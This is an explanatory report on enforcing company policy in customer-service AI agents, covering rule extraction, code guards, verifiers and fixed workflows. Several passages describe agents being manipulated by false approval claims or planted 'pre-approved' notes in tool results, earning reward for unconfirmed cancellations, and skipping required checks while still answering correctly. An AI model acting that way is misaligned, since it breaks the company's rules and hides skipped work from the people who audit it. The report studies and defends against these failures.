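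Training a model on a company's own policy is harder to judge. Yao and colleagues suggested it as a possible fix, but Kang and colleagues point out that the leading models are closed, so customers often cannot retrain them. When a policy changes, a company can update a prompt with one edit, but a model trained on the old rule may need new training. Training can also reward violations. If the reward depends only on the final state of the database, an agent can receive full reward for a cancellation the customer never confirmed. *Rollout-Time Intervention* trains agents for this kind of service work and measures success by the final state, which could not reveal whether they skip confirmation.

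Developers also train models to rank their instructions, so that the company's policy outranks customer messages and tool results. Kang and colleagues did not measure the effect of that training, but their attack tests suggest how much a better ranking could help. In the first attack, customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request. In the second, they claimed to have completed the required checks earlier. The third planted a fake "pre-approved" note in the results of the agent's lookups. Without any attack, GPT-5.4 refused correctly all four times on 18 of the 24 refusal tasks. Under the three attacks, it did so on 18, 17 and 16. The attacks therefore lowered the total by at most two tasks, while the model fell short on six without any attack, and ranking instructions correctly does not help a model that has misread the policy or the booking.

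### Whether better models will be enough

One reason to keep a rule layer, however good models become, is that their output involves chance. Training can make a forbidden refund very unlikely, but not impossible. Testing cannot rule it out either. If an agent breaks no rules in 300 independent test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Real customers are also not a random sample, and one who finds a wording that gets the agent to break a rule can use it again or post it online. Code that blocks the cancellation of uninsured economy tickets after 24 hours will block all of them, whatever the customer writes.

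That argument is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. The code is only as good as someone's translation of the policy, and as Kang and colleagues note, formal checking after the translation does not show that the translation was faithful. For example, a guard that left out tickets the airline itself had cancelled would wrongly refuse those customers. Checks can also block actions that policy permits, which is how one set of guards lowered Sonnet 4.6's airline pass^4 by 14 points. And companies have always relied on human staff without a guarantee that they will follow the rules.

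Even if compliance is never certain, one can argue that better models will make the layer redundant, because a low enough failure rate is as good as a guarantee. The trend supports this argument. The best airline score in these studies rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 82% for Sonnet 4.6 in two years. In telecom, OpenAI lists GPT-4.1 at 44% without reasoning, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at almost 99% with it. Scores on the banking test may well rise too. Better models also gained less from outside help. Kang and colleagues' verifier added twelve points for GPT-5.4 and Gemini but only six for Sonnet.

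However, high scores have not carried over well to unfamiliar tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generated new and more varied tasks for the same three service desks. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 28% and 61% on them, down from mostly between 82% and 94% on the standard tasks. The new tasks were harder by design, so some drop was inevitable. But a company's own cases are not in the benchmark either, and some will be just as hard.

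Volume also matters, because a desk that handles 10,000 requests a month at 98.9% accuracy still gets about 110 wrong. How much those errors matter depends on what the agent can do. The trend suggests that the layer will have to step in less often, and for cheap, reversible actions it may soon cost more than it saves. An airline could let a good model set baggage fees on its own and refund the occasional $50 overcharge. For actions the company can't undo, the relevant figure is how often the agent does something forbidden when a customer tries to make it do so, which was 20% for GPT-5.4. Newer models with full reasoning would probably do much better, but they would have to cut that rate by a factor of 200 to reach one in a thousand.

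## Turning written policy into rules that can be checked

A rule layer can only enforce rules that are stated precisely enough for a program, a second model or a person to check. Policy documents are rarely that precise, because companies write them for human staff, who fill gaps with common sense. Building the layer therefore starts with a list of individual rules, each naming the action it governs and the facts needed to check it.

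### From documents to single rules

The main policy document seldom contains every rule. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a corporate lending policy at the Austrian bank Erste Bank that has 90 numbered paragraphs and points to 38 other documents and references. An agent's tool descriptions also contain rules, such as the permitted format of a value. Other rules come from law, contracts and the habits of experienced staff.

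Some paragraphs of a written policy don't concern the agent. Voboril had a model keep a paragraph only if it set a requirement for the content of a loan application and a sample application contained the relevant information. This left 34 to 36 rules per run. Many of the other paragraphs covered internal matters, such as who may approve a loan. A company building an agent should set these aside for later, because it will need them when deciding who approves the agent's actions.

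The next step is to split compound sentences, especially where "or" joins several conditions. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that extracts business rules to test agents against them, divides the airline's cancellation rule into six cases. Four permit the cancellation, one for each condition that is enough on its own. In the two that forbid it, the customer has either no insurance or insurance that doesn't cover the reason, and none of the other conditions holds. A common mistake is to treat a cancellation as forbidden because one condition fails. A ticket bought two weeks ago fails the 24-hour condition, but the customer can still cancel it if it is in business class.

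Each rule then needs to be attached to the tools it governs. A rule attached to too few tools leaves gaps, as with the confirmation rule whose list of examples omits cancellation, while one attached to too many can stop the agent from working at all. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that compiles policies into automatic checks. It reports that a model turned a retail instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookups that perform the authentication. No conversation could have got past the first step.

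Some rules, such as a ban on giving customers subjective recommendations, don't apply to any particular tool. Others require the agent to act. Zwerdling and colleagues point out that a check before a tool call can't catch an agent that wrongly refuses to cancel, because that agent never makes the call.

Someone must also identify the facts each rule depends on and where to find them. Quan and colleagues translate "the order has been delivered" into a table, a field and a value (orders, status, delivered), and a program confirms that the field exists. If the field doesn't exist, the company has to start recording the fact or leave the decision to a person.

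A rule's wording determines what happens when a fact is missing. In the scheme Yu and colleagues use, a prohibition blocks a call while a condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until a condition holds. If the system has no record of a customer's consent, "block if the customer has refused" lets the call through, while "block until the customer has agreed" stops it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for confirmation and authorisation.

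One complying and one violating example make the rule concrete. For the 24-hour condition, both examples could use an unused, uninsured economy ticket for a flight the airline is still operating, bought 23 hours ago in the complying example and 25 hours ago in the violating one. Zwerdling and colleagues have a model write such examples for each rule, to help human reviewers and to test the guard code that the model generates later.

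Finally, the policy's owner, the person with authority to change it, should approve each rule alongside its source sentence and examples. Although an engineer can confirm that the code matches the rule, only the owner can confirm that the rule matches what the company wants. The review screen that Zwerdling and colleagues built also shows which sentences of the policy have no rule attached, which gives the reviewer a place to start looking for omissions.

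### What a check must see

The facts behind a rule determine what kind of check can decide it. Some rules need only the arguments, the values in the tool call itself. The airline's limit of five passengers per booking is one of these. Other rules depend on current records, earlier events, what the customer said, the order of steps or human judgement. The cancellation policy needs most of these:

| Part of the cancellation policy | What a check must see |
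|---|---|
| The agent has the customer's user id and the reservation id | The conversation, and the records that match them |
| The agent has obtained a reason | The conversation |
| The customer has not flown any part of the trip | Flight records |
| The booking is less than 24 hours old | The booking time and the current time |
| The airline cancelled the flight | Flight records |
| The reservation is in business class | The reservation record |
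| Insurance covers the reason | The insurance record, the stated reason and sometimes human judgement |
| The customer agreed after seeing the details | The conversation, including the order of summary, "yes" and tool call |
| A partly used trip goes to a human | Flight records, and the steps of the handover |

No row can be checked from the arguments alone, because `cancel_reservation` receives only a reservation id. No row depends on earlier events alone either, though a careful check would include whether the agent had already used the customer's "yes" for a different cancellation. The retail policy has a clearer example of a rule that depends on earlier events, which is that the agent can call the exchange tool only once per order.

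Kang and colleagues sorted the airline policy in a similar way and classed 29 of its 43 requirements, or 67%, as procedural. In their later count, all 28 retail requirements and 49 of the 50 in telecom were procedural. Ordinary code can still check some of these, because "procedural" covers every requirement that can't be checked from the call's arguments alone, including those that need only a database lookup. According to the labels in the airline catalogue, 10 of the 29 procedural requirements need only a lookup. Code that can read the company's records could therefore decide 24 of the 43, and the other 19 depend at least partly on the conversation. In retail, half of the requirements need only a lookup. Telecom is harder because 27 of its 50 requirements depend on the order of steps.

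The shares also depend on how finely one splits the policy. Kang and colleagues count the four alternative grounds for cancelling as one requirement that needs both records and conversation, although three of the four need only records.

### How well models extract the rules

A language model can do much of this work, but it misses some relevant passages. Zwerdling and colleagues mapped the airline policy to its tools by hand and compared five models' mappings with theirs. Depending on the model, 82% to 88% of the passages it picked belonged in the mapping (precision), and it found 55% to 83% of the mapping's passages (recall). GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini tied for the best F1, a score that combines precision and recall, at 0.80.

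Adding unrelated retail policies after the airline policy lowered GPT-4o's F1 by about 18%, to 0.65, and adding irrelevant airline rules lowered it almost as much. F1 fell less when the relevant policy came last, but a company would do better to remove unrelated material before extraction.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones seem to miss less. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a checklist for each airline tool, and a second pass compared the checklists with the policy. Their manual audit found that the checklists stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, covered 8 in part and missed one, a ban on changing cabin after the customer has flown any segment. The audit counts requirements rather than passages, so its figures are not directly comparable with the older recall scores.

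The checklists also gave one group of customers three free bags instead of four. The 2024 policy allowed three, but the audit doesn't establish where the model got that number. An owner still has to check the numbers in a list like this before signing off on it.

Repeating the extraction shows whether a model is consistent. Voboril ran Claude Opus 4.8 over the bank's policy five times, and 33 of 37 distinct rules appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. This is encouraging, but comparing runs can't reveal a rule that the model misses every time.

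A rule can also cover the right passage and still be wrong. When Yu and colleagues used a much smaller model, with 26 billion parameters, 29 of its 79 candidate airline rules and 7 of its 53 retail rules could not work as written. Some required customer approval just to look something up, and others depended on a value that the tool doesn't accept. Simple automatic checks against the list of tools caught these faults.

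Those checks missed an error in a rule extracted from the telecom policy. The policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the extracted rule forbade payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rule to recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful cases. Testing the rule on a single example that complied with the policy would also have exposed the error.

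Another common fault is a missing condition. Quan and colleagues judged 88% of 551 extracted rules correct, and 17 of the 66 faulty ones had dropped a condition. One of these let the agent compensate a gold member who had never complained. Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (*SAGE*, 2026) extracted 3,896 rules from 115 company guideline documents for data-labelling projects and sent 28.6% of them to human reviewers. *GUIDE* (2026), which has the same document and rule counts, reports that most of the rules sent for review captured the main case but missed edge conditions. Automatic scores determined which rules needed review, so the 28.6% measures the reviewers' workload rather than the error rate.

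Missed rules deserve the most attention from reviewers. Reviewers can delete a superfluous rule in seconds, as Zwerdling and colleagues note, but they have to go back to the written policy to find a missing one. After launch, a superfluous rule causes refusals that show up in logs and complaints, while a missing rule lets forbidden actions through with no sign that anything went wrong. In the retail test by Yu and colleagues, 40 violations got past the extracted rules. Of these, 21 fell under two clauses that the extraction had missed entirely, and 13 more got through because the confirmation rule was not attached to the tool for changing a customer's address.

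Unnecessary rules do little harm only if someone catches them before launch. About half of the successful telecom conversations included a payment request, so the inverted rule would have disrupted a large part of the service.

### When the policy does not settle the case

Even a perfectly extracted rule can't be clearer than the policy it comes from. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which translates policy documents into machine-readable rules, lists ambiguous and context-dependent language as a cause of incomplete or incorrect rules. The airline's confirmation rule, for example, leaves unclear whether a customer who wants to cancel three bookings can say "yes" once to the whole list or must say it for each booking. Yu and colleagues applied both readings to the same conversations to measure how often an agent with no rule layer broke the airline policy when it changed data. The rate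 was 66.3% if every change needed its own "yes", but 36.8% if one "yes" could cover a list. Until the owner chooses a reading, the company can't tell from these figures how well its agent complies.

Two clear rules can also conflict once a builder attaches them to a tool. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets any customer change cabin if the flights stay the same. One tool, `update_reservation_flights`, makes both kinds of change. The extracted rule in Yu and colleagues' test blocked both, and so did a hand-written rule used for comparison. Narrowing the prohibition to calls that change the flights fixes this. If two rules actually conflict, the owner should state which takes priority, as with overlapping rows in a decision table, so that the model doesn't have to choose.

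Some rules are so obvious to staff that nobody writes them down. In an example from Quan and colleagues, a customer called Alice asks for an extra bag on Bob's reservation, and the agent adds it and charges Bob's card. The rule that customers can change only their own bookings appears in neither the policy nor the tool descriptions. In the researchers' tests, 45 of the 89 rules that one model broke were unwritten, as were 44 of the 121 that another broke. Most of these unwritten rules concerned invalid values in tool calls, while 8 and 9 of them, respectively, involved other people's records.

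Kang and colleagues, by contrast, counted a reservation-ownership check in their checklists as an error, because the policy did not contain it. Both judgements make sense, since one is about fidelity to the text and the other is about what a business would accept. An extraction tool can suggest an ownership rule, but the policy's owner has to decide whether to adopt it and, if so, should add it to the policy.

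Unwritten exceptions need similar treatment. If supervisors routinely waive a return deadline after a bereavement, an agent that follows the written policy will be harsher than the staff it replaces. Erste Bank's lending policy is a useful model. Its annex names 16 exceptions that may be permissible but that account managers must document. Voboril's checker reports these separately from violations and correctly marked 11 of 13 known exceptions in real loan applications. A retailer could likewise name the bereavement waiver, specify who may grant it, and let the agent request it but not approve it.

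Other decisions need discretion, such as whether a customer's unusual medical problem counts as a health reason under the insurance. Trying to list every illness would probably produce a long rule that still misses some cases. The company can instead define exactly when a case goes to a person and leave the judgement to that person, as the decision-model standard allows.

A check may fail to reach an answer because a fact or a rule is missing. The agent can often find a missing fact by looking it up or asking the customer. If no rule covers the case, the agent should hold off on any action that the company can't easily undo and pass the case to a person. Refusing by default may deny the customer something they are entitled to. Sedigin and colleagues turn each gap in the guidelines into a specific question for the person responsible, and the answer can become a new rule, so that the next customer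 with the same problem doesn't have to wait for a decision.

### Where to enforce each kind of rule

A sensible default is the simplest mechanism with access to all the necessary facts. For many rules, that is a guard, which is ordinary code that runs before a tool call and allows or blocks it. Rules that depend on the meaning of a conversation usually need a verifier, a second call to a language model that checks whether the action complies. A rule that depends on several kinds of fact can have several checks. When a customer asks to cancel under insurance, for example, a guard can confirm that they bought the insurance, a verifier can compare their stated reason with what the insurance covers, and a person can decide doubtful cases.

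| What the rule depends on | Example | Where to enforce it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call's arguments | At most five passengers per booking | A guard, or the tool itself | The call contains everything the check needs, and code gives the same answer every time |
| Current records | No cancellation once the customer has flown a segment | A guard that looks up the record itself | The agent may have misread the record or opened the wrong one |
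| Earlier events | One exchange per order | A guard with access to a log of past actions | The same call can be right the first time and wrong the second |
| What was said | The customer agreed to the cancellation | A verifier that reads the conversation | Customers express consent in too many ways for a list of keywords |
| The order of steps | Confirm that a bill is paid before telling the customer so | A workflow engine, or a verifier that follows a workflow graph | A check on a later tool call comes too late if the agent has already skipped a step |
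| Human judgement | Whether an unusual illness counts as a health reason | Human approval before the action | The policy gives no test that a program could apply, and someone must answer for the decision |

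## Deciding which steps the workflow fixes and which the model chooses

A company can enforce some rules either by checking the agent's actions or by not leaving the choice to the model. Suppose customers must prove their identity before they get a refund. A guard can block refund calls for unverified customers, or a workflow can run the identity check before it calls the model. The model can't skip the check in the second design, but someone has to know in advance where the check belongs. Making this choice for each step determines how much of the process is fixed and how much the agent decides.

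### Four designs, from fixed workflow to free agent

The most restrictive design is a fixed workflow that calls a model only to read or write text. *How a structured workflow can rein in AI’s rogue agents* (Bulycheva and Schmedders, 2026) describes one for reviewing contracts at a law firm. Ordinary code identifies the type of contract and the governing law. A series of model calls extracts particular clauses, such as the liability cap, and rules compare them with the firm's policy. The model then drafts a summary for a lawyer to approve. The steps always run in this order, so the firm can predict the cost and explain to a client how it reached a recommendation. But the designers have to extend the workflow for each new kind of contract. A model's misreading can also affect later steps. In an example the paper repeats from McKinsey, an agent classifies short-term debt as income, and the error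 passes into the credit score and the loan decision.

A looser design fixes the steps but lets an agent carry out some of them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the team behind a system that helps clinicians get approval from insurers. The system always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks, but an agent decides how to complete each step. This design handles more varied cases, and the workflow still guarantees the order of the steps, though not what the agent does within each one. Designers have fewer branches to maintain, but they must test each agent step separately. The design is weakest when a problem affects more than one step. For example, if the medical review suggests that the coverage record is out of date, the agent can't go back to check it unless the workflow has a path for that.

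Further along the range, the agent runs the conversation but must follow a playbook (a set procedure) for certain requests. An airline's agent might discuss destinations freely and switch to a playbook when a customer reports a lost bag. If software runs the playbook's steps, they are guaranteed to happen, but if the steps are text in the prompt, the model may skip one. Staff can edit playbooks in plain language, but each playbook needs a trigger, and the triggers start to overlap as the collection grows. An unusually worded request may then set off the wrong playbook or none.

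The design that leaves the most choice to the model is a free agent whose actions are checked by guards and verifiers. The agent can combine tools in ways no designer planned, like the airline agent that offered to cancel and rebook a ticket it could not change. The checks guarantee that the agent won't take the forbidden actions they cover, but they can't make it take a required one, such as filing a report after a complaint. When a rule changes, the company can often edit one check instead of redrawing a process, but it needs checks for every harmful action the tools allow. This design fails when nobody has written the relevant check, or when the agent keeps retrying a blocked call while the customer waits.

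### Matching the design to the task

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with a workflow and moving to an agent only when the task requires one. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which describes a system for assigning customs codes to goods, favours workflows for tasks whose stages are stable and known in advance. A workflow can still suit requests that vary in wording, as long as the steps stay the same. For example, customers can ask to cancel a booking in many ways, but a model can recognise them all as the same request and pass them to one workflow.

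How serious an error would be and whether it could be reversed are best considered together, and both can vary within a single task. For example, a Salesforce article mentions claims systems in which agents handle small reimbursements on their own but need a person's approval above a set amount.

The need for an audit trail is a strong reason to fix steps in the workflow, because a correct answer doesn't show that the agent did the required work. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave four models a written procedure for verifying business customers. For each model, between 31% and 49% of correct answers came from runs that used fewer than half of the expected tools. A bank that must prove it checked its customers would fail an audit on those cases, even though the answers were right.

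Frequent rule changes are a reason to keep rules separate from the workflow, but not necessarily to give the agent more freedom. If a bank stores a loan limit in a decision table, it can change the limit without changing the workflow's steps. A rule in a prompt is just as quick to edit, but someone has to test whether the model follows the new version. Letting the agent choose the steps, subject to checks, becomes more attractive if the steps themselves change every few weeks.

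The three tasks below come out differently on these criteria:

| | Baggage question | Booking cancellation | Loan approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of requests | Many wordings, usually one lookup | Unpredictable conversation, few possible outcomes | Varied documents, same stages |
| Cost of an error | Often about $50 a bag | The price of a trip | A bad loan or an unfair refusal |
| Reversibility | Easy to refund | Difficult if the seat or fare has gone | Difficult once the bank has paid out |
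| Audit trail | The conversation is usually enough | The grounds for cancelling and the customer's "yes" | Every check and the reason for the decision |
| Rule changes | Allowances change, the lookup doesn't | Conditions change occasionally | Limits change more often than stages |
| Suggested design | Free agent that can only read data | Agent for the conversation, fixed steps for the cancellation | Fixed workflow, with a model to read and write text |

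For the baggage question, the agent should look up the allowance in a current table through a tool call. It doesn't need access to tools that change anything.

A cancellation workflow should let the model choose the steps until the customer decides to cancel, and fix them after that. The customer may begin by asking for a different flight and settle on cancelling only after several messages, so a rigid script would get in the way. Once the customer has decided, software can read the reservation, evaluate the conditions, show the details, wait for a "yes" and cancel. The customer can still leave this sequence at any point before the last step.

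Processing a loan application requires little improvisation. A model can extract income from payslips and draft the explanation to the applicant, while a decision table grades the application and a person decides the exceptions. A bank can also let the model choose how closely to examine an applicant, as long as the model can't choose less scrutiny than policy requires.

### Governed APA: a minimum level of caution

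Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, built Governed APA, a system for setting up new employees at a contact-centre company. The workflow is fixed, as are actions such as creating accounts and mailboxes, but a model chooses where the person will work, which role profile applies and how much scrutiny the case needs. The scrutiny levels, from least to most cautious, are standard, enhanced and human approval required.

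Each choice goes through the same procedure. Software first checks that the employee's record is complete and in the right format. The model then receives the record and a closed list of options, and must return one option with a confidence score and a reason. If the reply is invalid, for example because it names an option that isn't on the list, a fixed rule decides instead. If the reply is valid, code applies the policy. Where policy settles the answer completely, as with the place of work, the code overrides any other choice. For scrutiny, it works out a minimum level, which Pacella and colleagues call the floor:

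final level = the more cautious of (the model's choice, the policy floor)

The fixed rule also keeps the final level at or above the floor, whatever the model returns. The floor is human approval for anyone with high data access who is a contractor or has managerial seniority. It is enhanced scrutiny for other people with high access and for other contractors, and standard scrutiny for everyone else. In one example, the model proposes enhanced scrutiny for a contractor hired as a supervisor with high data access. The code raises this to human approval, and the sensitive parts of the setup wait until someone signs off.

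Pacella and colleagues tested the design on 166 synthetic employee profiles supplied by the company, of which 43 required human approval. They used two small models, Qwen2.5 and llama3.1, with about 8 billion parameters each. Without the floor, Qwen2.5 chose enhanced scrutiny instead of human approval for all 43, although in one case its stated reason described the profile as risky. It was still 74% accurate on whether a case needed approval, because most didn't. Llama3.1 sent all 43 to a person, but also sent 10 that didn't need approval.

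With the floor, both systems sent all 43 cases for approval. Llama3.1 still sent 8 others unnecessarily, because a floor can raise scrutiny but not lower it.

The experiment shows that the code works, but it is weak evidence that models ignore policy. Pacella and colleagues told the models to prefer cautious options for high data access but deliberately left out the actual rule, to show that any improvement came from the code. Qwen2.5 therefore failed to apply a threshold it had not been given. A fixed rule with no model also scored 100%, but this was guaranteed because the correct answers came from the same policy.

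The company would have done better without a model for this decision. In one run, the floor changed 143 of Qwen2.5's 166 choices. The design makes more sense when a model can detect a reason for extra caution that the policy's fields don't capture. Pacella and colleagues suggest using it for customer checks at a bank, but they have not tested this. Policy could require enhanced scrutiny for every politically exposed person, and a model could add it for other customers. The guarantee also assumes that the fields are correct. If a model has already misread debt as income, the code may calculate the wrong floor.

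### IBM's five checkpoints for a general agent

Governed APA puts limits on single choices inside a fixed workflow. IBM's framework starts from an agent that plans its own work across many tools. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, add policies to IBM's open-source agent CUGA at five points:

| Checkpoint | What the software does | Can it stop an action? |
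|---|---|---|
| Request intake (Intent Guard) | Ends the run if the request matches a forbidden one | Yes, before the agent starts |
| Planning (Playbook) | Adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt | No, it advises the model |
| Tool use (Tool Guide) | Adds instructions or warnings to tool descriptions | No, it advises the model |
| Approval (Tool Approval) | Looks for listed tools in the code the agent has written and pauses | Yes, unless the company has set approval to automatic |
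| Output (Output Formatter) | Puts the final answer into a required form | No, the actions are over by then |

The first four can work together. In IBM's healthcare demonstration, a user asks for nearby primary care doctors. A playbook makes the agent look up the user's insurance first, then translate "primary care" into the internal code 25 and search for providers. A tool guide adds the instruction to request every page of results.

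Another demonstration shows why one stopping point isn't enough. The Intent Guard blocks a request to delete every contact in a customer database. It compares the request with keywords and with the meaning of known examples, so a reworded request can get past it. When one does, the agent writes code to delete a database, and Tool Approval pauses the run until a person confirms. Tool Approval is harder to evade by rewording because it checks the tools in the code, not the user's wording.

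Success rates rose with policies on both of IBM's test sets. The open model GPT-OSS-120B went from 75% to 100% on 27 insurance service tasks and from 49% to 82% on 26 back-office tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 81% to 96% and from 50% to 69%. The extra instructions increased token use by about 50% for GPT-OSS-120B on the insurance tasks and more than tripled it for GPT-4.1 on the back-office tasks.

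These gains are weak evidence about enforcement. The paper's appendix lists five policies for the back-office tasks and labels four as playbooks and one as a tool guide. All five work by giving the model better instructions. They also address particular failures on the same 26 tasks. One has the agent divide by the number of job openings when a user asks how many candidates they "usually" get, which changed a wrong answer of 2,913 to the correct 73. A company can usefully repair known failures this way, but the scores don't show how the agent would handle new requests or how often the two stopping points would catch a harmful one.

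### Scripted steps on commercial platforms

Commercial platforms let companies mix fixed and free steps without building the machinery themselves. The descriptions here are the vendors' own.

Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, has a language called Agent Script. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics*, instructions after an arrow (`->`) run the same way every time, while text after a vertical bar (`|`) goes to the model to interpret. The platform works through the instructions from top to bottom and calls the model only when the prompt is complete, as Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control* explains. An identity check in the fixed instructions therefore runs before the model can respond. A script can also withhold a tool unless the customer is verified, as an example in Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* shows.

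Salesforce product directors Kharrat and van Leuken describe six levels of control in a guide to the platform. At the lowest, the agent chooses actions from their descriptions alone, and at the highest, Agent Script fixes the path. They warn against scripting everything, because a single script for 500 kinds of IT request would be a "maintenance nightmare" in which each policy change could break something else. They suggest writing separate fixed procedures for important actions, such as password resets, and letting the model decide which one a request needs. They also recommend scripting the start and end of a conversation, such as authentication and closing steps, and leaving the middle to the model.

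Two examples in the guide show what can go wrong with scripts. The first is a legal disclaimer that the model supposedly has to output word for word. But the disclaimer follows a vertical bar, which according to Salesforce's documentation marks text for the model to interpret. A company legally required to show the exact wording should test this or send the text from code. The second example automatically approves loans for VIP customers without a credit check. The script would apply that rule exactly, even if the rule is bad.

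Moveworks, another vendor, divides the work similarly in its *Agentic Automation Engine*. "Compound actions" run a chain of calls to other systems and return only the final result to the model. "Policy validators" enforce business rules outside the prompt. "Slot resolvers" identify the right record when, for instance, a user asks about "Jamie" and the company employs twelve people with that name.

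Moveworks writes that a model might follow instructions nine times out of ten. Salesforce puts the figure at 95% and calls a 5% failure rate unacceptable for order returns. Both companies sell products meant to fix this problem, so these numbers are better read as illustrations than as measurements.

### The brittleness objection

Companies turned to agents partly because scripted chatbots failed whenever a customer did something the designers had not foreseen. Fixing the steps in advance seems to bring that problem back. A language model removes one cause of it, since customers no longer have to phrase a request in a way the script recognises, but it doesn't help designers foresee every case.

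Schabert and Peters gave four models 13 business procedures from a benchmark, either with the whole procedure in the prompt or one step at a time. In the second case, a server released each step only after the model had reported on the previous one. Step-by-step delivery raised the share of runs that used at least half of the expected tools from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%. That is a lenient measure, and when Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, two of the four models did slightly worse with step-by-step delivery.

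Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 points for the three larger models, while the smallest showed no clear change. On the procedure for verifying business customers, DeepSeek V3.2 got 73 of 90 cases right with the full text but only 35 step by step. It had used shortcuts to reach 36 of those 73 correct answers, which accounts for nearly all of the drop. Results were also worse on procedures with many branches. In video classification, correct answers from runs that followed the procedure fell by 22 points on average.

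Part of this loss occurred because Schabert and Peters' server didn't use the result of one step to choose the next, so the model had to handle branches without seeing the later steps. An ordinary workflow engine evaluates such conditions itself, and Schabert and Peters identify this as the next feature to add.

A badly written procedure does more harm when the workflow fixes the steps, but its faults are easier to find. Schabert and Peters found mistakes in the procedures during pilot runs and corrected them before the main test. One customer-service procedure checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved, and step-by-step delivery scored 14 points below the full prompt. The step records showed where the fault was, an automated editor reordered the checks within a minute, and the gap shrank to 4 points.

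*LLM-as-Code* (2026) takes the case for restraint further, arguing that giving loops, branches and sequencing to a model is a mistake that no improvement in models can fix. The argument is persuasive for work that a company can specify in advance, such as processing 200 invoices, where a program won't lose count. It is less persuasive for a conversation in which the customer changes their mind, because nobody can write down the sequence beforehand. GPT-5.4's retail score was lower with a workflow graph in its prompt, which also suggests that a fixed sequence suits such conversations less well.

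Companies have mostly limited their agents' freedom so far. Of the 20 deployed systems that Pan and colleagues studied in depth, 16 used predefined workflows, and only one, running in a sandbox, let an agent explore without such limits. In their wider survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. However, the data come from April to November 2025, and the researchers recruited many participants through their own networks. The same teams might allow today's models more freedom.

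A company can also make a workflow more flexible without giving up its order. In *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026), an agent monitors cases in an existing workflow and recommends changes when a case doesn't fit. Policies limit what the agent can recommend, and the workflow engine still carries out the steps.

Other systems use models to reduce the work of writing fixed workflows. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model writes the business logic in advance as code that must pass validation before the company uses it. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) starts with an agent and turns its proven runs into fixed workflows. It estimates that a task uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens when an agent runs it, 1,000 to 5,000 in a workflow with a few model calls, and none in a fully coded one. The agent still handles unfamiliar cases, so designers don't have to foresee everything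 at the start. But a run can reach the right answer after skipping a required check, as many did in the business-verification test. Someone should compare each run with the policy before making it permanent, or the company may make an occasional shortcut its standard procedure.

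## Checking each tool call with code

A prompt cannot block a tool call, such as one that cancels a ticket, once the model has issued it. LangChain's *Build a Customer Support Bot*, a tutorial on building an airline assistant, recommends enforcing policy inside the tools or APIs because the model can always ignore the text it is given. A guard is ordinary code that enforces the policy, either inside the tool or just before the tool runs.

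### How a guard works

Suppose the agent writes a call to `cancel_reservation`. The software that runs the agent pauses the call and starts the guard for that tool. The guard reads the reservation from the company's database, gets the time from the server's clock and applies the rule. If the rule allows the cancellation, the software runs the call and the agent sees the usual result. Otherwise the tool does not run, and the agent receives a message explaining why.

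A short guard for the airline's cancellation rule could look like this in Python:

```python
def guard_cancel_reservation(reservation_id):
    r = get_reservation_details(reservation_id)   # company record
    flights = get_flight_records(r)               # company record
    age = server_time() - r.booked_at

    if any(f.flown for f in flights):
        return block("The customer has already flown part of this trip. "
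                     "Transfer the case to a human.")
    if age < timedelta(hours=24):
        return allow()
    if r.cabin == "business" or any(f.cancelled_by_airline for f in flights):
        return allow()
    if r.has_insurance:
        return ask_verifier("Does the insurance cover the customer's reason?")
    return block("This ticket is at least 24 hours old, is not business class "
                 "and has no insurance, and the airline has not cancelled a "
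                 "flight. Tell the customer that it does not qualify.")
```

The benchmark's policy, which *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reprints, fixes the current time at 3 p.m. on May 15, 2024. At that moment, the guard gives these answers for three unused economy tickets whose flights are still running:

| Booking | Age | Insurance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
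| Booked May 14, 9 a.m. | 30 hours | No | Block, with the last message |
| Booked May 14, 7 p.m. | 20 hours | No | Allow |
| Booked May 1, 3 p.m.; the customer is ill | 14 days | Yes | Ask a verifier |

In the second case, "allow" means only that the ticket qualifies. A separate check has to establish whether the customer has confirmed the cancellation. The guard can't settle the third case because the customer's reason is only in the conversation.

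The wording of the block message affects what the agent does next. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) tested two messages with five Qwen models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The first said only that the call had not run, while the second also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. With the second message, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 because agents repeated the same call less often. The share of blocked actions that agents later completed properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. This share should never reach 100%, since many of the blocked actions were not allowed under any conditions.

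Task success was 72.7% with no guard, 68.9% with the bare refusal and 70.9% with the hint. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant. The difference between the two refusals could be due to chance, but a useful message takes almost no effort to write.

### Why the booking time must come from the database

A guard can allow a call that breaks the rule if it relies on facts supplied by the agent. Suppose the agent has to include an `hours_since_booking` value in the cancellation call. The guard would then need only one line of code, but if the customer with the 30-hour-old ticket claims to have booked this morning, the agent may enter 6. The guard would let the call through because 6 is less than 24.

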